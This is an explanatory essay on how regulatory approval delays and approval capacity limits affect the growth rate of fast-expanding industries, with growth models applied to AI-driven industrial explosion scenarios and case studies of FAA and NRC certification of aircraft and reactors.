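# Approval Delays, Approval Capacity and the Speed of Economic Growth

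## What is the difference between an approval delay and an approval capacity limit?

In most countries, a company needs a public regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, carry passengers in a new type of aircraft or start up a new nuclear reactor. Approval takes time, and regulators have limited staff. Either can slow an industry, but in different ways, and the difference matters more the faster the industry is trying to grow.

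One imaginary regulator, the slow agency, spends five years on every application but can work on any number at once. Another, the small agency, needs six months for each but can decide at most twenty a year. When each agency receives ten applications a year, companies get an answer four and a half years sooner from the small agency. If filings then rise to forty a year and stay there, applicants at the slow agency still wait five years, and five years after the increase it starts issuing forty decisions a year. The small agency still decides only twenty, so its backlog grows by twenty applications a year. Four and a half years after the increase, a new applicant there also faces a five-year wait, and the wait keeps growing by a year every year.

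### Delay, capacity and backlog

The slow agency has a long *approval delay*, the time from when an application is filed to when it is decided, including time for the tests the regulator requires. The small agency has a low *approval capacity*, the number of applications a regulator can decide in a year. The *backlog* consists of applications that have been filed but not yet decided.

Little's law, a theorem about queues, relates these quantities. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* writes it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive and W is the average time each one spends there. The textbook chapter *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* credits J. D. C. Little with the first formal proof. The proof in *A Simpler Proof of L = λW* makes no assumption about the pattern of arrivals, the time each case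 takes, the number of people serving the queue or the order in which they take the cases. With ten filings a year, the slow agency therefore has 10 × 5 = 50 applications pending on average, and the small agency has 10 × 0.5 = 5. With forty filings a year, the slow agency has 200 pending on average and still keeps up with new filings.

So a large backlog is weak evidence of a shortage of capacity. At twenty filings a year, the slow agency carries 100 pending cases indefinitely. The small agency also has 100 pending cases four and a half years after its surge, but its backlog will keep growing to 200 and beyond. An observer could not tell the agencies apart from those two backlogs alone, but could do so within a year or two by watching the waiting time as filings rose. Little's law relates long-run averages, and the small agency's queue has no long-run average after the surge because it keeps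 lengthening. A better guide to a newcomer's wait there is the backlog divided by the number of decisions a year, which gives 100 ÷ 20 = 5 years if the agency takes cases in order.

The two problems also have different remedies. Doubling the number of reviewers at the small agency would let it decide forty applications a year and stop its backlog from growing, although each review would still take six months. The slow agency's five-year delay might not get any shorter with twice as many reviewers, if it consists of tests that cannot run faster. Real regulators usually have both problems to some degree.

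### Growth rates, growth loops and explosive growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion every year. That proportion is the growth rate, g. If growth is continuous, the quantity doubles every 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. According to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. At that rate, it doubles every 23 years.

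Growth of this kind often comes from a growth loop, a process whose output becomes its input. Machine tool factories are an example, because some of the tools go into building more factories. How long each turn of the loop takes and how much it adds determine the growth rate.

Economists distinguish between two effects a policy can have on a growing economy. A *level effect* is a one-off change in output that leaves the later growth rate unchanged, while a *growth effect* is a lasting change in the growth rate. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, called this distinction fundamental to thinking about policy changes. Suppose a regulation reduces output by 10 percent once, and the economy keeps growing at 3 percent. It will always be 10 percent smaller than it would have been, which puts it about three and a half years behind. If the regulation instead lowered growth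 from 3 percent to 2, hardly anyone would notice in the first few years, but after 69 years the economy would be about half the size it would otherwise have reached, and the gap would keep widening. An approval delay has a growth effect if the approval is inside the growth loop, so that every turn of the loop has to wait for it, and a level effect if the approval is outside.

The question matters more if growth is about to become much faster. *Explosive growth* means growth of world output about ten times faster than in the past century. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent a year, or a doubling every two to three years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) refines this by requiring output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count.

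The usual argument for explosive growth starts from labour. An economy can invest in more machines and research, but it cannot manufacture more workers. AI that could do most human work would remove that limit, because firms could invest their profits in more AI workers, whose output would fund still more. Erdil and Besiroglu add that these workers would do research, and that output would jump if automation spread across many tasks in a short period. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that figure.

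Robots would extend the loop to physical production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers robot factories that build more robot factories. One of its estimates starts from American manufacturing in 2022, which produced roughly half the value of its physical capital. If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management by AI would cut the initial doubling time to about a year, by this estimate. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. An industry that could double its output every year would otherwise grow 32-fold during a five-year wait for an approval.

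### How regulators approve an aircraft, a reactor and a drug

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a new aircraft through seven phases, according to its *How it Works* (2026). The manufacturer briefs the agency and applies for a *type certificate*, the approval of an aircraft design. The two sides then settle which rules the aircraft must meet, and the FAA writes special conditions for any novel feature the existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. It prepares for production while the FAA audits the factory's quality system. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, and flight tests follow. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* generally require these tests to include at least 150 hours of flying to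 show that the aircraft is reliable, or 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft. The FAA issues the type certificate once it finds that the design meets the rules and that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe. Approval to mass-produce the aircraft comes last. An application for a large transport aircraft is valid for five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start, and a manufacturer that overruns may have to meet newer rules.

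A nuclear reactor needs approval for its site as well as its design. Under the traditional American procedure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a construction permit and then an operating licence. According to the NRC's 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company submits a safety analysis covering the design, the site and hypothetical accidents. Before construction may begin, NRC staff and then an independent advisory committee review the analysis, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, and a three-member board holds a public hearing. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which authorises construction and, on conditions, operation. The plant may start only after the NRC verifies that the builder has completed the inspections and tests specified in the licence. A third, optional framework called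 Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports; the NRC expects it to cut duplicated reviews and let developers complete licensing in stages.

Most of the work on a new drug comes before the application to sell it. The developer tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals, then notifies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wants to try it in people. The agency has an initial 30 days in which it can stop the trial, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. After the trials, the developer files a new drug application containing all its data, and the FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. According to *Step 4*, an FDA guide for patients, a medical officer and a statistician then review the clinical results, a pharmacologist reviews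 the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to check whether anyone has invented, altered or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision. The review takes six to ten months, and the six-month goal is for priority drugs. This review is only the last part of the approval delay as defined above, because the human trials that the FDA requires come earlier, under a separate filing.

### Designs, production lines, sites and units

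These procedures differ in what the regulator approves. It can approve a design that may be copied many times, a production line, a site, or each unit that leaves the factory. The table lists the main American approvals by what they cover.

| What the approval covers | Aircraft | Reactor | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Type certificate | Design certification or standard design approval | New drug application |
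| Production line | Production certificate | Manufacturing licence | Part of the new drug application |
| Site of use | None | Early site permit | None |
| Each unit | Airworthiness certificate | Construction permit and operating licence, or combined licence | None for most drugs |

An aircraft needs an approval in three of the four rows, but the approvals are not equally burdensome. Every aircraft must have its own airworthiness certificate to fly, even if its design has a type certificate. If the factory holds a production certificate, each new aircraft can get its airworthiness certificate "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. A manufacturer without a production certificate may build under the type certificate for up to six months, during which the FAA has to be more closely involved. An archived FAA notice, *Production Under Type Certificate Only*,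 warned such manufacturers that the agency's limited resources might delay the inspections. The same design from the same factory can therefore meet a capacity limit or avoid it, depending on whether the regulator has approved the production line or must look at each aircraft.

Reactor approval has stayed closer to unit by unit. A company can get a site approved before choosing a reactor, which the NRC calls "banking" the site. A reactor vendor can likewise have a standard design certified without naming a site. When a power company applies for a combined licence using both, the NRC does not reopen the questions it has already settled. But ten identical plants have still traditionally needed ten licences, even if the later ones involve much less work.

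The NRC has proposed to loosen this for microreactors (very small reactors) and others of comparable risk. Under *Proposed Part 57*, a single application could cover many reactors of one standard design at different sites, and a factory with a manufacturing licence could build reactors and load their fuel before shipping them. The rule was still a proposal in May 2026. In late October the NRC finalised another measure, on the use of test data from government reactor programmes. It was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the 2025 executive order behind both measures, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026).

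The distinction matters a great deal for fast growth. Suppose a factory makes 100 machines in its first year and doubles its output every year, so that ten years later it makes 102,400 a year. If the regulator approves only the design, it makes one decision before the first machine is sold, and the factory can then copy the design without waiting for another design review. If the regulator must decide on every machine and can manage only 1,000 a year, the factory reaches that limit in its fifth year, when it would otherwise make 1,600.

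Even when a regulator approves designs, its workload still depends partly on the volume of production. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, who oversee factories and aircraft already in service as well as new designs. If the fleet doubled every year, overseeing it would take more and more of their time.

Design approvals could also delay improvements to robots. In Forethought's model, robots of a fixed design multiply at a constant rate, leaving aside shortages of resources. Growth accelerates only as better technology makes robots cheaper to build, and Forethought expects the stock to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If each better robot needed a new design approval, factories could keep making the old model at the same rate while the new one awaited approval. Aviation already works this way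 under Part 21. A manufacturer can keep building a certified aircraft for as long as its certificate stands, and the certificate has no fixed expiry date, but a change extensive enough to call for a substantially complete new investigation requires a new type certificate.

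## Does a fixed approval delay postpone growth or slow it?

A five-year wait for approval postpones an industry's growth if it happens once, and slows it if it happens every time the industry expands. In either case, the loss is easy to calculate and is larger the faster the industry would otherwise have grown.

### A delay outside the growth loop

Suppose that robot factories build more robot factories, and that they also make medical scanners. A scanner needs a regulator's approval before a hospital can switch it on, but the factories' own machines need none. The number of scanners ever made grows as e^(gt), where t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. If every scanner waits d years for approval, hospitals can use at time t only the scanners made by time t − d. The number in use is therefore proportional to

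e^(g(t − d)) = e^(−gd) × e^(gt)

The last factor is the growth path without a delay. The delay multiplies it by e^(−gd), which is the same every year, so the delay has a level effect, meaning that hospitals have fewer scanners but the number still grows at the rate g.

A level effect can be very large. With growth of 3 percent a year and a five-year delay, e^(−0.15) is 0.86, so hospitals have 14 percent fewer scanners than they would without the delay. If output doubles every year, g is 0.69 and e^(−3.45) is 0.03, so hospitals have 97 percent fewer scanners. In both cases they are five years behind, and in the fast economy the number of scanners in use still doubles every year. If hospitals eventually have all the scanners they want, those facing the delay reach that point five years late, and the gap then disappears.

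A single wait before the loop starts works the same way. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that slow adoption of AI that could do human work at a competitive cost "at worst" delays an industrial explosion. He adds that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is right for a wait that happens once.

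The growth rate may also be rising, in which case users of the delayed product see the lower rate of five years ago. Comparing growth rates at a single date would then make the delay seem to slow growth, although it has only postponed the acceleration.

### A delay between separate generations

Now suppose that the factories' own machines need approval. The simplest case is one in which each design generation has to finish before the next can begin, because engineers need experience with one machine to design a better one. Let R be the factor by which output rises from one generation to the next, T the years needed for designing, building and learning, and d the approval delay. After n generations, output has risen by a factor of R^n, and n(T + d) years have passed. The growth rate is therefore

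g = ln R / (T + d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Population biologists use the same formula, with R as the number of offspring per parent and T + d as the length of a generation. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, extended this kind of demography to technologies. New units there count as births, which firms finance from the sale of earlier units, and scrapped units count as deaths.

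In this formula, the delay slows growth. If each generation doubles output and takes one year without approval, a five-year delay stretches the cycle from one year to six and cuts g from 0.69 to 0.12. In an industry that takes 23 years to double output, the same delay stretches the cycle to 28 years and slows growth from 3 percent a year to about 2.5. The proportional loss of growth is d/(T + d), the share of the cycle spent waiting, which is 83 percent in the fast industry and 18 percent in the slow one.

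So the value of working faster depends on how long approval takes. Better AI might cut design and construction time almost to zero, but if each generation doubles output and approval takes five years, output still cannot double more often than every five years. Larger gains per generation help, and a developer facing a long wait has good reason to put more improvements into each application. But the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the factor by which each generation multiplies output. For output to double every year on a six-year cycle, each generation would have to multiply it by 64.

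### A delay with continuous reinvestment

Most industries do not stop investing while they wait for the last round of equipment to start work. Let k(t) be the amount of capital in use, meaning factories and machines, and let A be the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year. Without a delay, capital grows at the rate A. If every new unit has to wait d years between construction and use, the capital that enters service today is what the smaller stock of d years ago produced:

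k′(t) = A k(t − d)

Here k′(t) is the rate at which capital in use increases. To find the steady growth rate, try a solution in which k(t) grows as e^(gt). The left side becomes g e^(gt) and the right side A e^(g(t − d)), and dividing both by e^(gt) leaves

g = A e^(−gd)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the same delay holds back a faster-growing economy more. The faster an economy grows, the smaller its capital stock was five years ago relative to today's, and the less that older stock contributes now. For any positive A and d, exactly one positive g satisfies the equation. Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, interpret this g as the highest growth rate the economy can attain, since reaching it means reinvesting everything.

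The table shows how an approval delay affects an industry that would otherwise double every year (A = 0.69). For comparison, it also shows growth in separate generations, each of which doubles output and takes one year plus the approval time.

| Approval delay (years) | Growth rate with continuous reinvestment | Doubling time with continuous reinvestment (years) | Doubling time with separate generations (years) | Units waiting per unit in use, continuous reinvestment |
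|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 11 | 3.6 |

A five-year delay removes about two thirds of the growth rate. A delay of about 3.7 years is enough to bring growth below 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. If growth without a delay were 3 percent a year, a five-year delay would lower it only to 2.6 percent.

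The third part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same equation to distinguish two cases. When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, growth stays close to A, and making capital more productive raises growth almost one for one. When the delay is at least as long as the doubling time, growth rises only logarithmically with A. With a five-year delay, making capital ten times as productive would raise the growth rate from 0.22 to 0.52, a little more than double, whereas without the delay the rate would rise tenfold.

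### Can output double faster than the approval delay?

Average doubling time can be shorter than a single approval delay if each generation increases output enough. For example, if each generation multiplies output by ten, with one year of work and five of waiting, output grows tenfold every six years and doubles every 1.8 years on average. More generally, if each generation takes T years of work and d years of waiting and multiplies output by R, the average doubling time is shorter than the delay exactly when R exceeds 2^(1 + T/d), which is about 2.3 in this example. If separate generations each at most double output, a doubling takes at least one full cycle, including the delay.

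With continuous reinvestment, output can double in less time than an approval takes, even without large gains. In the table, it doubles every 3.1 years despite a five-year delay. In general, this happens whenever the delay is more than twice the undelayed doubling time. At exactly twice, the doubling time equals the delay. Output can grow this fast because factories keep building throughout the wait. With a five-year delay, machines finished a year ago have four years left to wait, those finished two years ago have three, and some enter service every day. About two finished machines are waiting for each one at work.

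An industry that starts with an empty pipeline does worse at first. Suppose it has one factory's worth of capital, could double every year, and faces a five-year wait on everything it builds. No new capital enters service for five years. The industry has about 4.5 times its original capital in use by year 10 and about 14 times by year 15. Without the delay, it would have had about 1,000 times its original capital by year 10 and more than 30,000 times by year 15. A delay on capital that is used to build more capital therefore both postpones growth and slows it, and an observer in the first few years could not tell how much of the shortfall was temporary.

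### Waits that firms can start early

The delay equation assumes that a firm must build the machine before the wait can begin, which is not always true. If each application needed only a site and some paperwork, a company that expects to build 32 times as many plants five years from now could file for all of them today. The approvals would arrive as the company needed them, so its capital could keep growing at the rate A despite the five-year delay, as long as the regulator could handle applications at 32 times the current rate of construction.

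A wait slows the loop only if the application needs something that the previous round must supply. That can be money and materials, as when a finished machine stands idle until an inspector has passed it. It can also be knowledge, as when engineers cannot finish a new design until they have seen how the last one performs. The need for money is why the timing of payments matters. Fernández and Ruiz, in *Time-to build, growth and welfare*, analysed a growth model in which capital takes time to build, and found that the long-run growth rate depends on how a project's financing is spread over time. Two approvals of the same length can therefore have quite different effects, depending on whether the applicant pays for the plant before or after the wait.

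It also matters how much of the loop's capital has to wait. Suppose that only a tenth of it needs approval but that the industry cannot do without that tenth, as with a power plant that serves many factories. To have enough approved capital in five years, firms must build it now in the much larger quantity they will need then. If s is the share of capital in use that needs approval, and the proportions are fixed, the growth equation becomes

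g × (s e^(gd) + 1 − s) = A

With A = 0.69, a five-year delay on a tenth of the capital lowers growth from 0.69 to 0.41. A delay on all of it lowers growth to 0.22, so more than half of the loss comes from the first tenth. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing can replace the delayed capital. If firms could use an already approved substitute at a modest extra cost, the loss would be smaller.

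### Time-to-build in growth economics

Economists have long studied delays of this kind as time-to-build, the interval between the decision to invest and the point when the new capital becomes productive. Fabbri and colleagues trace the idea to William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and credit Michał Kalecki with the first study, in 1935, that linked it to fluctuations of the whole economy. In Kalecki's model, an investment produces nothing for a fixed period and then becomes fully productive at once, much as an approval works. For actual construction, Fabbri and colleagues cite a dataset of American firms compiled by Petya Koeva in 2000, in which installing a facility takes about two years on average, in both booms and recessions.

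Much of this literature is about cycles. If firms stop investing for a year, less capital enters service when the delay ends, which lowers output and investment in that year too. According to *Modified neoclassical growth models with delay* (2013), Asea and Zak showed in 1999 that time-to-build can cause such cycles by itself in a simple model with one capital good. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (2008), Bambi added the delay to an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital and no other input runs short. Bambi proved that the economy has a single steady growth path and approaches it in waves. For the industry in the table with a five-year delay, the longest-lasting of these waves has a period of about 6.8 years and shrinks by about 85 percent per cycle relative to the trend. A few years of data after a new approval requirement would therefore be a poor guide to its long-run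 effect.

Time-to-build lowers the long-run growth rate in an AK model, but not in the standard growth model of Robert Solow. Long-run growth in Solow's model comes from the labour force and technology, and neither depends on how quickly new capital comes into use, so a delay lowers output without lowering long-run growth. Matsumoto, Molnár and Szidarovszky (2025) found in *The discrete Solow model with time-to-build* that a sufficiently long delay can also produce economic cycles. Present economies are closer to Solow's model, because firms cannot manufacture workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, the economy would behave much more like an AK model, and a delay that now lowers output would also lower the long-run growth rate.

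People also consume part of what an economy produces, so actual growth is below the maximum. Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi (2012), in *Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects in the time-to-build AK model*, studied how the delay, the interest rate and consumption smoothing are linked. In the version that Fabbri and colleagues solve, the maximum growth rate g is also the real interest rate, and the solution implies that a planner would choose growth of (g − ρ)/σ, where ρ measures impatience and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With illustrative values of 0.02 for ρ and 1.5 for σ, a five-year delay would reduce the chosen growth rate from 0.45 to 0.14. A longer delay lowers the return on saving, and higher saving cannot restore the lost growth, because the delay also lowers the rate that the economy would reach if it saved everything.

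### Investment delays in models of AI-driven growth

Erdil and Besiroglu check whether investment delays would undermine their case for explosive growth. In their model, realised investment, I, is an average of past saving in which older years count for less and less. It moves toward current saving at a speed η, so the average lag is 1/η years:

K′ = I and I′ = η(sY − I), with Y = AK

Here K is capital, Y is output and s is the share of output saved. Without a lag, the economy would grow at the rate As. With the lag, the growth rate λ is the positive root of λ² + ηλ − Asη = 0. When η equals As, λ is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, times the undelayed rate. Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect minor and conclude that forecasters can safely ignore it because the uncertainty about A and s is much greater.

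The paper's algebra is right, but the value of A it uses to interpret the result is wrong. It takes A to be 2/3 per year and infers that delays matter little unless they are much longer than 18 months. Its own formula for growth from digital workers gives A of about 1.5 per year when an AI worker costs $15,000, its central estimate. The paper appears to have inverted the figure, since 1/1.5 is 2/3. With A at 1.5, its rule of thumb implies that delays would begin to matter at around eight months.

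That rule leaves out the saving rate, which works in the opposite direction. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the undelayed growth rate As is 0.3, just enough for explosive growth on their definition. Growth then falls to 62 percent of that rate, or 0.19, when the average lag is 3.3 years. The economy would have to save 40 percent of its output to restore growth to 0.3. So the lag matters for an economy near the threshold. Their broader conclusion is safer, because an economy headed for much faster growth could lose 40 percent of that growth and still grow many times faster than today's.

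The averaging also makes their delay milder than a fixed approval delay of the same length. With an average lag of five years, 18 percent of an investment takes effect within the first year, while a product under review for five years contributes nothing until the review ends. If the growth rate without delay is 0.69, an average lag of five years lowers it to 0.28 in their model, and a fixed delay of five years lowers it to 0.22. For ten years, the rates are 0.22 with the average lag and 0.15 with the fixed delay.

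Binder's estimate uses more detailed data. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, revised in May 2026, starts from American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder adds the buildings and equipment that each industry needs and how fast they wear out, then replaces the workers in the model with computing power and robots whose bodies cost $30,000. The result is the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if they reinvested all their output. This rate is 0.56 a year if plants operate as they do now, and 0.79 if they run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. The calculation assumes no technological improvement beyond what automation itself requires.

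These figures assume that new capital becomes productive immediately. Binder then adds separate lags for structures and equipment. If equipment has no lag, a half-year lag on structures lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68, a one-year lag to 0.60 and a two-year lag to 0.49. The reason is the same as in the delay equation. At an interest rate of 5 percent, tying up money in a building for two years adds about 10 percent to its cost. But in an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same materials could have more than doubled output in that time.

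Structures make up roughly half of the capital in this model. If all capital had a two-year lag, growth would fall to 0.37 instead of 0.49, according to the one-sector delay equation with A = 0.79.

Binder's summary estimate also allows for costlier mining and energy, which bring growth down to 0.70 before any lags. Lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures reduce it to 0.59, a doubling every 1.2 years. If plants could run every hour of the week, the same lags would reduce growth from 1.20 to 0.95. The faster economy thus loses 21 percent of its growth rate and the slower one 16 percent. Consumption reduces growth more than the lags do, from 0.59 to 0.32 in Binder's illustration.

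These lags seem reasonable for construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Binder counts only about half of the construction time as lag because builders pay for materials gradually. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own lags and finds growth of 0.68, close to the simpler model's result before the extra mining and energy costs.

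### From construction lags to approval delays

None of these lags is for certification. Binder's scenario for an economy run by advanced AI explicitly removes all regulatory and administrative time and shortens construction to the fastest times demonstrated. It also leaves out order backlogs, so an aircraft counts as taking 9 to 12 months to assemble even if a buyer would wait years for one. Binder's finding that output could still double in well under two years therefore concerns physical construction, and is compatible with approval delays having no effect on growth or a very large one.

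Putting Binder's growth rate of 0.79 into the delay equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of approval delays, though the resulting figures are not Binder's. This assumes that every round of expansion needs a new approval, that firms must pay for the capital before the wait begins, and that the wait applies to all capital equally. Growth would then be 0.24 a year with a five-year delay and 0.16 with a ten-year delay. Output would double every 2.9 or 4.3 years, compared with about 11 months without any delay. If only half of the capital needed approval and firms could not substitute the other half for it, a five-year delay would still hold growth to about 0.29.

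Faster production methods would not help much under those assumptions. The third part of Binder's series estimates that better use of existing and historical methods could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months. If those rates are used as values of A, a five-year approval delay would reduce them to 0.27 and 0.35. Doubling productivity would shorten the doubling time only from about 2.6 years to 2.0.

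The assumption that every round needs a new approval is the weakest part of this extension. If factories may copy an approved design, Binder's rates need no correction for approval after the first design is approved, and the delay slows only the arrival of better designs. If each design depends on experience with the previous one, the generation formula applies to design improvement, and the rate of improvement falls by the share of each design generation spent on approval.

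## How much of a design generation does certification take?

On a rough count, approval took up a fifth of the eight and a half years between Boeing's application for the 787 airliner and the plane's first passenger flight. It accounts for about the same share of the time planned for TerraPower's first nuclear reactor. The 787's approval delay was more than eight years if counted from application to decision, but Boeing spent most of those years designing and building the aircraft, which it would have had to do anyway. Approval slows a design generation only by its *added time*, meaning how much sooner the product would have entered service without it. Nobody records that figure, so any estimate depends on judging which work would have happened without a regulator.

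### Five programmes and their dates

The table covers five programmes. The 787 was the first major airliner made mostly of composite materials. The 777-9 is the first version of the 777X, an enlarged 777 with new engines and folding wingtips. Joby Aviation is developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically on six tilting propellers and carries a pilot and four passengers. NuScale Power has won approval for two versions of a small reactor, the second with about 50 percent more power. TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

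| Design | First application | Main milestones | Approval | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | March 2003 | Rollout July 2007, first flight December 2009 | August 2011 | In service since October 2011 |
| Boeing 777-9 | December 2013 | First flight January 2020, first certification flights with the FAA July 2024 | None yet | First delivery planned for 2027 |
| Joby air taxi | November 2018 | Final design rules March 2024, first aircraft for FAA tests powered up November 2025 | None yet | First passengers planned for 2027 |
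| NuScale, 50 megawatts | December 2016 | Technical review finished August 2020 | January 2023 | No plant built |
| NuScale, 77 megawatts | December 2022 | Accepted for review July 2023 | May 2025 | No plant in operation |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer Unit 1 | March 2024 | Environmental review finished October 2025, safety review December 2025 | Construction permit March 2026 | Under construction, operation planned for 2031 |

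Official documents give different dates for some of these applications. The FAA's announcement of the 787's approval, reproduced in AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011), dates Boeing's application to 28 March 2003. A data sheet from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, gives 1 October 2006. For the 777-9, the FAA (2019) gives 6 December 2013, the FAA's *Special Conditions* for the folding wingtips gives 12 May 2015, and a later FAA notice gives 19 August 2022.

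The likely reason is that applications expire. FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-lift* (2024) explains that Joby's application was valid for three years, and that the agency extended it and moved the date that fixes the applicable rules to June 2022. The 787's later date fits this pattern. It falls just under five years before approval, and EASA, the European regulator, lists it as the reference date for the aircraft's requirements. Measuring approval delays from the latest date on file therefore greatly understates them. By that measure, the 777-9's delay is a little over four years so far, although Boeing first applied 13 years ago.

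### The regulator's review

The reactor records come closest to isolating the time spent on review, because a company files a largely finished safety case and then waits. The NRC's technical review of NuScale's first application took 44 months. The second application took 29 months from filing to approval, including seven before the NRC accepted it as complete.

TerraPower waited about two years for its Kemmerer construction permit. It applied in March 2024, according to the NRC (2026), and the commissioners approved the permit on 4 March 2026. The 18-month figure that both sides cite covers only the period from the NRC's acceptance of the application to the end of its safety review.

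Those two years leave out a lot of preparation. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026) reports more than four years of work with NRC staff, about half of it before the company filed its application. Madison's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that TerraPower wrote six white papers and 15 technical reports for the agency and spent more than a million staff hours on the application, or more than 500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Some of this work was engineering that any reactor would need, and some was explaining the technology to NRC staff, who had to be trained in it, according to an NRC official Madison interviewed. No published record separates the time spent on each.

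TerraPower still needs an operating licence. It aims to apply by March 2028, according to company slides published by the NRC, and plans to load fuel in 2030, according to the trade magazine POWER. The licence review will delay operation only if it is still under way when the plant is ready.

For aircraft, the regulator's work runs alongside the manufacturer's from the start. FAA specialists spent more than 200,000 hours on the 787's type certificate. That is about 100 person-years, or a team of about 12 working full-time from application to approval. These hours don't measure how long Boeing spent waiting for answers, and there is no public log of that.

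The best available proxy for the time certification adds is the 20 months between the 787's first flight and its approval. Six test aircraft flew more than 4,645 hours in that period, about a quarter of them with FAA crews. Boeing would have flown many of those hours anyway to find out whether the aircraft worked, so 20 months probably overstates what certification added at this stage. Certification may also have slowed the earlier design work, which the 20 months don't include.

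### Testing and redesign by the manufacturer

The 787 spent longer on the ground after its rollout than it spent in flight testing. The aircraft Boeing presented in July 2007 was largely a shell, and it did not fly for another 29 months while the company dealt with missing parts, work that suppliers had left unfinished and a weakness where the wings join the fuselage. Those months are part of the time between application and approval, but the regulator did not cause them.

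The 777-9 is harder to judge. It first flew almost seven years ago and still has no type certificate. airliners.de's *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* (2026) reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in September 2026 that some tests could slip into 2027 because the engines were awaiting approval. Seals in those engines were not durable enough, and the engine maker, GE Aerospace, began delivering improved ones in August. Eastmoney's *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证* (2026) reports that Ortberg said on 27 October that the FAA had still not authorised Boeing to complete the certification flights. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* forecasts another delay to certification.

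Boeing and GE are responsible for part of this wait, since an airline would not want an engine with short-lived seals even if the FAA accepted it. Another part is the time the FAA takes to check the fix and authorise the remaining flights. The available documents don't give the number of months for each, so a certification share for the 777-9 would be a guess. The aircraft is already seven years behind its original schedule, but not all of that delay is regulatory.

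The NRC cannot have caused much of the delay to TerraPower's reactor. In 2021 the company planned to apply in mid-2023 and start commercial operation in 2028, according to POWER. It now expects to start in 2031, even though the NRC finished its review five months ahead of the first timetable, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Fuel was one cause. In December 2022 TerraPower announced that it expected a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier of the fuel it needed was in Russia.

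### Waiting for rules that did not exist

A company can apply to certify a novel product before the regulator has rules to judge it by. When Joby applied in November 2018, the FAA had no design standards for powered-lift aircraft, which take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. The FAA published the final criteria for Joby's aircraft in March 2024, so setting them took 64 months, about two thirds of the time since Joby applied.

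The rules had seemed settled much earlier. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Initial Systems, Compliance Reviews for Aircraft Certification* says that the company and the FAA signed an initial version of the requirements in 2019 and a fuller one in 2020. In 2022 the FAA changed its legal approach, deciding to treat such aircraft as a special class. It proposed new criteria that November and revised them substantially after 46 commenters responded. For example, it changed the provisions on dangerous propeller vibration and dropped a proposed requirement for a device to deter birds.

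Joby completed two of the FAA's five certification stages before the criteria were final. It finished the second stage, agreeing how to show compliance, in February 2023 (Joby Aviation, *Joby Completes Second Stage of Certification Process*, 2023). It finished the third, detailed certification plans, in February 2024 (Joby Aviation, *Joby Completes Third Stage of FAA Certification Process*, 2024). When it finished the second stage, Joby expected its certificate in late 2024 (Weitering, 2023).

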